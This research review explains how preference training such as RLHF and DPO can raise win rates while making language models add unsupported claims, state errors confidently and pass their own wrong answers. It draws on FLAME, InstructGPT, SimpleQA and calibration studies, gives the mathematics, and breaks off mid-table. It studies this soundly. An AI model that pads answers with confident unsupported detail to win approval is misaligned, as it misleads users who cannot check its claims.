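# Why language models can win more preference comparisons while getting more facts wrong

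## Preference pairs, win rates and measures of factual accuracy

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of the further training that turns it into an assistant relies on preference comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers also use these comparisons to rank finished models. The comparisons are quick to collect and work for requests that have no single right answer, such as a poem or advice. But they measure approval, and people can approve of things that are false. A model may therefore win more comparisons while making more errors or stating its errors more confidently. The open question is whether judges favour confident, detailed, list-structured writing independently of its correctness, and when that makes a model less accurate.

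### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The contractors had passed a screening test, but they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. When criteria conflicted, OpenAI asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

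*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows three ways to collect preferences: an eight-point scale that forces a choice, a five-point scale that allows a tie, and a thumbs up or down. Nearly everyone then reduces the result to chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of the preference and usually the reason for it. In Lambert's example, an imagined annotator prefers the answer "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". The label doesn't record whether the annotator looked up the date.

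Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use preference pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers and is meant to predict human preference. They usually assume that the gap between two scores determines each answer's chance of winning. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. With a gap of one, the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of the time, and with a gap of two, 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

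*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference optimization, meaning any training that makes a model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Neither includes a step that checks facts, so truth affects the outcome only if the judges noticed it.

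### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. It means little without the name of the opponent. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

The judges may be members of the public, as on the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote. They may also be model judges, which are language models that choose in place of a person. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 prompts, a strong model such as GPT-4 chooses between the tested model's answer and one from a fixed reference model. Model judges are cheap, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that ranking models by these judges' raw verdicts can produce a different order from ranking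 them by human votes.

Length is the best-known source of distortion. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a model could raise its AlpacaEval win rate just by writing more, so a later version of the test estimates the win rate as if the answers were equally long. That correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. However, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate needs some short and some long answers from every model. If a model writes only long answers, the effect of length cannot be separated from that of quality. Style control applies the same kind of correction to formatting, such as lists and headings.

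Model judges also differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the name "verbosity bias" to a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on padded answers, three favoured the longer version, a Claude model favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Even a win rate perfectly corrected for style would still measure preference, so a length-controlled win rate of 60% is compatible with almost any level of accuracy.

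### How researchers measure accuracy

Long answers are hard to grade because they mix true and false statements, often in one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. When asked for biographies of 183 people, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT scored 42%.

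FActScore does not penalize an answer for omitting facts. A model can raise its score by writing less, and the average excludes refusals, so Min and colleagues advise also reporting the number of facts and the abstention rate (the share of prompts that get a refusal or an "I don't know"). They also found that facts late in an answer are less often correct than facts near the start, so longer answers may well have lower precision even when the model's knowledge is unchanged. The number of errors can also rise while precision stays the same. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision in their tests, but GPT-4's biographies contained about 61 facts each, compared with 37 for ChatGPT. At equal precision, GPT-4 would make roughly 1.6 times as many unsupported statements per answer.

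*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extends the method beyond biographies. It extracts only claims that are verifiable in principle, skipping advice, opinion and metaphor, and checks each one against up to ten Google Search results. It also measures coverage through recall, which is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by a target number K, capped at one. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. K is usually the median number of claims that the tested models produce, so a group of wordy models raises K for every model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs.

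A claim labelled "unsupported" may still be true. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, search results supported 55% of them and contradicted 2.8%. For the rest, the results were inconclusive, often because none mentioned the exact connection the claim made. VeriScore is still used, for instance in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where GPT-5 checks the claims. But Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question.

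Short questions avoid most of these problems. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, released, contains 4,326 questions with a single indisputable answer each, and grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade changes how models compare:

| Model (2024 versions) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
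|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude, but it also gave far more wrong answers. Which model is more accurate depends on how heavily wrong answers count against it, so Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each error. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, Claude scores higher. They leave open whether performance on short-answer questions carries over to long answers, where style can matter most.

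TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a narrower test, made up of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Lin et al. therefore score informativeness separately. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The benchmark is a poor measure of other errors, such as getting obscure dates wrong or inventing references. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) also shows that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false options differ in surface features.

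Many papers instead report a "hallucination rate", but the term has no fixed meaning, so two rates are comparable only if their definitions match. For InstructGPT, it was the share of outputs that contained information absent from the supplied text, on tasks such as summarization. Elsewhere it may be the share of answers to trivia questions that are wrong.

Assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer is worded whether or not it is right, needs to be measured separately from accuracy. SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if it is heavily hedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the wording of answers and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64% of the time compared with 40%, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been misled.

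### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a language model for a short biography of a minor composer. Answer A makes 10 claims, of which 9 are correct. Answer B makes 20, of which 17 are correct. Answer C is a refusal on the grounds that the model has too little information about the composer.

| Answer | Claims | Right | Wrong | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
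| B | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

B has almost twice as many correct facts as A but three times as many errors, so its precision is lower. A reader who doesn't check the facts sees only that B is fuller, and may well prefer it. The accuracy measures also produce different rankings. FActScore is higher for A than for B and excludes C. VeriScore is higher for A if K is 9 or less and higher for B if K is 10 or more, and it is zero for C. Only C is truthful by TruthfulQA's strict standard, though it is not useful.

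Preferring B can be reasonable. B has eight more correct facts than A and two more errors, so it is the better answer for anyone who thinks one error does less harm than four correct facts do good. That might be true for a person gathering leads to check later, but not for somebody writing an obituary. A reader who cannot spot the errors, however, cannot weigh them against the extra facts, and the preference label is the same whether or not the reader weighed them.

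"Worse accuracy" can therefore mean several things. If training moves a model from A towards B, precision falls and the error count rises. If it moves a model from C towards A or B, abstentions fall and the model begins to make errors. If training removes a "probably" or a "reportedly" from B's three wrong claims, the model states those errors more confidently, but every count in the table stays the same. A study that measures one of these outcomes may miss the others.

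Something close to the move from A to B has happened in practice. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already been through SFT. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new version's answers in 72.9% of comparisons. In biographies, unsupported facts rose by almost a third, from 26.8 to 35.0 per answer. Precision fell only slightly, from 44.7% to 42.3%, because supported facts also rose, from 21.1 to 24.6.

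### The claim and its three links

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a common explanation: human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns that bias, and the language model then learns to maximize apparent confidence at the expense of accuracy. Each of these three steps is a separate claim that needs its own kind of evidence.

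The first link is that judges reward style. Testing this requires varying confidence, detail or formatting while holding correctness fixed, because in ordinary data the longer answer may also be the better one. The second link is that training amplifies what judges reward. Annotators' slight preference for lists would matter little if training made the model use lists only slightly more often, but it would matter a good deal if the model came to use them much more often.

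The third link, that accuracy falls as a result, is probably the hardest to establish, because accuracy can fall for other reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks penalize "I don't know", so guessing improves scores regardless of what human judges prefer. This could explain a drop in abstentions. SFT on human-written answers may also teach a model to state things it doesn't know, before any preference pairs are used.

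A model can also win more comparisons while making up less information. InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3 and, on tasks with a supplied text, made up information about half as often (21% of the time against 41%). GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF, so this result cannot separate their effects.

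## Training experiments that measured both preference and accuracy

The most direct way to test whether preference training lowers accuracy is to train a model on preference pairs and measure its win rate and errors before and after. Few published experiments do all of this. Some measure accuracy but not whether judges preferred the trained model. Others, like the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, leave out the supervised fine-tuned model that came between the two.

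### FLAME and its extra errors

The FLAME experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closest to the full design. They applied SFT to the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 3,200 human-written answers. The SFT model then generated the preference pairs without human judges. It wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and graded them from 1 to 5. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one and the lowest-graded answer became the rejected one. Excluding ties, this gave 18,454 pairs.

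The grading instructions awarded points for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organization, and an expert, engaging and insightful answer. No points were for factual accuracy, although the instructions told the grader to use "web search knowledge as necessary". Any bias towards detail in these pairs therefore came from a language model and its instructions rather than from human annotators.

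DPO on these pairs produced the 72.9% win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Lin and colleagues then counted supported and unsupported facts in answers to three sets of prompts: the biographies, the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts, and 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from the FAVA collection. The figures are averages per answer, and the paper doesn't give the unit of length.

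| Prompts | Model | Length | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 1,221 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Biographies | SFT + DPO | 1,494 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval, factual | SFT | 969 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 38.6% |
| AlpacaEval, factual | SFT + DPO | 1,586 | 22.9 | 34.6 | 41.6% |
| FAVA | SFT | 912 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 54.4% |
| FAVA | SFT + DPO | 1,540 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 52.9% |

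The number of errors rose on all three sets, though by only one per answer on FAVA. Precision fell on two sets, including FAVA, and rose on the third. The fall on FAVA depends on how precision is averaged. Lin and colleagues compute it for each answer and then take the mean, so short answers count as much as long ones. If all the facts are pooled instead, precision on FAVA shows a rise, from 45% to 51%.

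The accuracy of the extra detail also varied a lot between prompt sets. After DPO, the average biography had a net gain of 11.7 facts, and supported facts made up 3.5 of that gain, or 30%. The supported share was 53% on the factual AlpacaEval prompts and 87% on FAVA. The most likely reason for the difference is that the biography set deliberately includes obscure people. When the prompt named Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one. For the much better-known Ji Sung, every version wrote a detailed and mostly correct answer. Extra detail seems to add the most errors when the model has little accurate information left to add.

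About four fifths of the increase in unsupported facts came from the DPO model making more claims, and one fifth from a lower share of its claims being correct. The SFT model averaged 26.8 unsupported facts per biography, and the DPO model averaged 35.0. If the DPO model had made its larger number of claims at the SFT model's accuracy, it would have averaged about 33.3. The drop in accuracy may also be an effect of length, since Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of an answer are less often correct. FLAME is therefore good evidence about detail but hardly any evidence about confident wording or lists, which Lin and colleagues did not measure.

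The 72.9% win rate is also harder to interpret because it isn't corrected for length. Across all of AlpacaEval, the average answer grew by 64%, from 897 to 1,470. Some model judges favour longer answers, so human readers might have given the DPO model a narrower win.

Lin and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, scoring answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. After DPO, one overlap score, BLEU, fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while another, ROUGE, rose from 0.20 to 0.54. They attributed the disagreement to the longer answers, and it is hard to conclude anything about truthfulness from these scores.

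### Adding pairs chosen for accuracy

Lin and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with a different grader, which split each answer into single facts, checked them against Wikipedia passages, and chose the answer with the highest share of correct facts. This produced 3,315 preference pairs, all for instructions that call for factual answers. They trained one version of the model on these pairs alone and another on these plus the ordinary pairs. The full FLAME method also changed the SFT stage by training the model, for factual instructions, on answers it had generated before any fine-tuning instead of human-written ones. The table shows the number of supported facts per answer, followed by the number of unsupported facts.

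| Model | Win rate against standard DPO | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| Standard DPO | 50% (by definition) | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| DPO, accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| DPO, both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 22.3 / 36.4 |

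The model trained only on accuracy pairs lost to standard DPO in preference comparisons, but by a smaller margin than the SFT model did. Nobody compared the two directly, but the accuracy-trained model probably would have beaten the SFT model. So preference and accuracy can improve together. Longer answers also don't have to contain more errors. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, the accuracy-trained model wrote 23% more than the SFT model and made a third fewer errors.

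The model trained on both kinds of pair is the most informative about the judge, because its AlpacaEval answers were as long as those of standard DPO (1,474 against 1,470). It made 17% fewer errors on the factual prompts in that test and included as many supported facts, yet its win rate across all prompts was only 51.7%. This is weak evidence that the judge was indifferent to errors, because only about 30% of the prompts are factual. A judge that preferred the more accurate model on 56% of the factual prompts, and was neutral on the rest, would produce about the same win rate.

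The accuracy gains call for caution, partly because the grader works much like FActScore, the final measure, so the model may partly have learned to write facts that this kind of checker accepts. The grader was also crude. When Lin and colleagues used it to rank answers by number of errors, the rank correlation with human annotation was only 0.34.

The altered SFT stage provides a second test of ordinary preference pairs, because it started the model at 19.5 unsupported facts per biography instead of 26.8. Standard DPO then raised the number to 28.7, an increase of 47%, and precision fell from 49.5% to 46.3%. The original result evidently holds for more than one SFT model. Adding the accuracy pairs here hardly changed the number of unsupported facts per biography (28.5), although it raised the number of supported facts.

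Llama-2-Chat, Meta's assistant version of the same model, had the highest win rate in the table and the most errors in both columns. It also had slightly fewer supported facts than standard DPO. Meta trained it on different data at every stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training. But it does suggest that training on self-graded pairs is not the only way a model can end up with both a high win rate and many errors.

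### A pilot in which more accurate examples did harm

Before the main experiment, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller one with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, training it only to write biographies. They wanted training examples more accurate than the model's usual output, so they gave relevant Wikipedia passages to a copy of the model before it wrote. With the passages, precision rose from 39.1% to 55.4%.

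They then trained the model to imitate these better biographies without giving it the passages. SFT on them gave a precision of 35.7%, slightly worse than the 37.9% from SFT on the model's own unaided biographies. DPO, with the Wikipedia-assisted biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, lowered precision much further, to 23.5%, and raised the number of unsupported facts per biography from 23.7 to 34.9.

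Lin and colleagues think that the assisted biographies contained facts the model did not know. Training on biographies of about 500 people could teach it to write with similarly specific detail, but could not supply the facts it lacked about other people. Precision rose to 41.6% when the unaided model wrote both answers in each pair and FActScore was used to pick the more accurate one.

Careless judging alone does not easily explain this result. Accuracy fell even though the preferred answers in the harmful pairs were, on average, much more accurate than the rejected ones. A judge who checked every fact would often have made the same choices. A preference pair records which answer is better, but not whether the model being trained could have known the information in the better answer. More careful annotators would not fix this, at least where the preferred answers come from a better-informed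 writer.

### How much of the loss comes from SFT?

In the main FLAME experiment, SFT added more unsupported claims than DPO did. Before any fine-tuning, with a few example biographies in its prompt, Llama 2 70B made 13.5 unsupported claims per biography, at a precision of 53.1%. After SFT on human-written answers, it made 26.8, at 44.7%. DPO then added another 8.2 per biography. The increase of 13.3 from SFT is less certain than the increase from DPO, because the example biographies may have helped the model before fine-tuning.

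Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the training stages separately in four small models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used roughly 100,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. After SFT, each model went through either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% (apparently relative to the starting score), mostly during SFT.

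SFT in this experiment meant training the model to imitate the preferred answers from those same preference pairs. Those answers may therefore have done a good deal of the harm, even though DPO and PPO added little. The experiment did not include an SFT run on the rejected answers, which would have helped to show whether the preferred answers were at fault or whether any fine-tuning on chat transcripts has this effect.

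The measure is also weak. TurnTrout showed that one can identify many correct answers in the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA from surface features alone. The models were weak too. Li and colleagues asked them to repeat the correct option, but before training, the smallest model repeated none of the options on 8% of questions. One sample output in the appendix gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one. Li and colleagues report no win rates, so we don't know whether judges would have preferred the trained models.

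*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, uses human judges to compare the same three stages: GPT-3, a version with SFT only, and the final model after RLHF. The hallucination rate again covers only tasks with a supplied text, and contractors judged which answers contained made-up information. OpenAI pooled the results across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
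|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Of all the experiments here, InstructGPT is the clearest case of people preferring a model that makes more things up. It hallucinated less than GPT-3, but the whole improvement appeared with SFT, so comparing only those two models makes RLHF seem to reduce hallucination. The RLHF model made things up more than twice as often as the SFT-only model, yet Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the RLHF models.

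The judges in this experiment could also see at least some of the errors. Contractors gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7, marked whether it contained a hallucination, and then ranked the answers. The higher hallucination rate comes from their own marks. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, so they may have considered an invented detail a small fault in an answer that otherwise did what the user asked.

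Part of the gap between 7.8% and 17.2% may reflect a different starting point. The SFT-only model had trained on the human demonstrations for 16 passes, but RLHF began from a different SFT model, which had made only two passes and had some ordinary web text mixed into its training data. The post also gives no margin of error, and its 17.2% doesn't match the 21% that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT.

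By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF improved results on TruthfulQA. For the largest model with a plain prompt, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 27% with SFT to 69% with RLHF. The SFT model was truthful on 52% of questions, but about half of those answers were uninformative. RLHF seems to have helped the model reject popular misconceptions even as it added unsupported details to summaries. Either test used alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of RLHF's overall effect on accuracy.

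Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With that prompt, and with example questions included, the largest SFT model was truthful on 85% of questions and InstructGPT on only 61%. Another version, which went through RLHF without the extra web text that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training, was truthful on 94%. Both RLHF models were trained with the same preference pairs, so the pairs can't be the only reason InstructGPT seems to answer when it should abstain.

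### Confidence that no longer tracks accuracy

A model can also become less trustworthy without getting more answers wrong. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, and a model is calibrated if those probabilities match its success rate, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability and the success rate.

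OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known result of this kind. Before post-training (all the training that follows the initial learning from text), the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, but afterwards they matched much less well. GPT-4 showed no measurable loss of knowledge, averaging 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI reports that post-training improved its results on measures of factuality. The calibration test compares only the start and end of post-training, so it doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the decline in calibration.

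*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of SFT and DPO by comparing three related models: Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with both SFT and DPO. The model with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training losses. Initial training and SFT both use a "proper" loss, a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The DPO loss is not proper, so a model can keep lowering it while its probabilities drift away from its success rate.

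The problem has persisted in more recent models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 25.2% for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and DPO, on questions from medical exams, and of 21.2% for GPT-4o. It then uses models without post-training to adjust the probabilities these models give their answers, which reduces the errors to 5.4% and 7.0% without needing any correct answers. If this adjustment can remove most of the error, much of the information about which answers are doubtful probably survives post-training.

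That is of little help to someone reading the answer, because chat assistants normally show words and not probabilities. Calibration results also don't establish that the wording became more assertive, since a model can give 99% probability to a sentence that begins with "possibly". Li and colleagues found a related change in their small models, whose output became steadily more predictable from SFT to PPO or DPO, but they measured this on prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

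A small experiment from January 2026 comes closer to what a user would see, because the model judged its own answers. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems, then check each solution and give a verdict of pass or fail. They used DPO to train one copy to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

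| Outcome | Before DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers that the model flagged | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
| Right answers that the model flagged | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

With DPO on solutions, the model got 47 answers wrong instead of 59, but the number of wrong answers it failed to flag rose from 19 to 26. A user who relied on the model's own check would have accepted more wrong answers from the more accurate model. With so few problems, both the rise in unflagged errors and the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The drop in the share of errors flagged is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

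DPO seems to have made the model more likely to pass any answer, right or wrong, since both copies also flagged fewer right answers. The removal of easy errors in training, leaving those that are hard to spot, can't explain the result for the copy trained on verdicts, because its accuracy hardly changed and it still flagged less than half of its errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimization itself raises a model's confidence in its output.

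The preference pairs in this experiment reflected only correctness. No judge chose the more confident or more detailed answer, and there was no win rate to increase. If this result holds up in larger tests, preference optimization can reduce a model's self-doubt as a side effect even without biased judges, and better labels might not prevent it.

### Whether the results carry over to newer models

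Most of these experiments used very old models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Llama 2 from 2023. The calibration results extend to GPT-4o and the self-checking result to Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Age probably matters most for the error counts in FLAME, because the number of errors that extra detail adds depends on what a model knows. Only 30% of the net additional facts in Llama 2's biographies were supported, compared with 87% on FAVA. A model with much broader knowledge might come closer to 87% even on obscure people.

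Access to sources should help as well. In FLAME's pilot, the Wikipedia passages reduced unsupported facts in the small model's biographies from 22.0 to 15.9 and raised supported facts from 14.4 to 18.6. If a current assistant searches before it answers, it may be able to give judges the detail they prefer with far fewer errors.

The effect also varies across models. In experiments on F-DPO, a variant of DPO that takes factual accuracy into account, the standard DPO baseline increased hallucination in five of seven models.

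The judging is the weakest part of this evidence. FLAME has the most careful count of errors, but language models made all of its preference judgments. InstructGPT has human preferences, but its hallucination rate covers only tasks with a supplied text. A stronger experiment would have people compare answers to factual questions from the SFT and DPO versions of one model, with some answers matched for length, and would then check every claim in the answers.

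## The mathematics of how preference training can lower accuracy

In the training experiments, preference optimization added errors for some models and prompts but not others. The mathematics behind RLHF and DPO may explain why. Under idealized assumptions, the exact condition for accuracy to fall depends on the starting model as well as the judges.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual rule for turning the gap between two reward scores into a chance of winning is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

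P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. To fit a reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer in each pair (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). This average depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

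Lambert points out that this single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and much else. Suppose that being correct adds 0.3 to an answer's reward and confident wording adds 1.5. Judges then pick the correct answer 57% of the time when two answers differ only in correctness, and the confident one 82% of the time when they differ only in confidence. They pick a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, though researchers have estimated such weights from human ratings.

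Random slips by individual annotators mostly shrink the gaps between rewards without changing which answers score higher. Unlike these slips, a bias that annotators share does not average out with more labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could create such a bias if they affect many annotators' judgments in the same way.

### A DPO update when the preferred answer is false

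DPO's loss on one preference pair is −log σ(m), where

m = β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_old(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_old(y_l | x))]

The policy π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes answer y to prompt x. The frozen starting model is π_old. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. A smaller value of the constant β allows the model to drift further from π_old.

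Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give an example of a pair that goes wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, annotators might prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". According to the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, a DPO update raises the log-probability of the Sydney sentence and lowers that of "Canberra", with a weight of β·σ(−m). Truth does not appear anywhere in this expression. (Their F-DPO method swaps the labels of such pairs before training.)

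A high initial probability of writing the right answer gives the model little protection. At the first step, m is zero and the weight is β/2, whether the model initially writes "Canberra" 90% of the time or 10%. If training on other pairs then makes "Canberra" more likely relative to "Sydney", m becomes negative and the weight on the Sydney pair increases.

How far the model moves depends on how much the annotators agree. If 80% of them prefer Sydney, the average loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, so m is about 1.39. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of Sydney against Canberra by four. If the model chose only between these two answers, a starting probability of 10% for Sydney would rise to 31%. With β = 0.1, the odds would grow about a million times, although real training usually stops long before reaching that optimum. If every annotator preferred Sydney, the loss would have no minimum,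 and training would keep raising the odds of Sydney.

### The policy that training aims for

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_old)

The average E is over answers the new policy writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The best possible policy has a simple form:

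π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(x, y) / E[w], with w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)

From here on, E means an average over the old policy's answers. Dividing by E[w] makes the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because the quantity being maximized equals β log E[w] − β KL(π ‖ π_new). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π_new. DPO has the same optimum if the preference pairs are plentiful and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

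In this idealized picture, training only reweights answers that the old model could already write. The size of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### When accuracy falls

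Let c equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The old model's accuracy on a prompt is E[c]. The new model's is E[c·w]/E[w], because training multiplies the probability of each answer by w/E[w]. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in accuracy = (E[c·w] − E[c]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(c, w) / E[w]

Since E[w] is always positive, accuracy falls exactly when the covariance Cov(c, w) is negative, which happens when wrong answers have a larger average weight than correct ones.

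*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for any bounded property of an answer and applies it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. (Its β is the inverse of the one here.) The paper also shows that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the old model's answers that have the property. Preference training therefore has little effect on accuracy for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and the risk is greater for questions it gets right only some of the time.

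The identity applies to each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average across prompts. The relevant comparison is therefore between confident and hedged answers to the same question. When the model is unsure, the confident answers may well be wrong more often, because they tend to be more specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date, and the first is much easier to get wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but this doesn't rule out a negative covariance, because models may hedge more on hard questions.

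### The same judges, with opposite results

Two invented cases show how much the effect of preference training on accuracy depends on the starting model. In both, β = 1, correctness is worth 0.3 and confidence 1.5, and the starting model is right 65% of the time and confident 40% of the time. In the first case, its confident answers are right 37.5% of the time and its hedged answers 83% of the time. In the second, both kinds are right 65% of the time.

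| Answer | Reward | Weight w | Case 1: old | Case 1: new | Case 2: old | Case 2: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1.8 | 6.05 | 15% | 32.4% | 26% | 53.6% |
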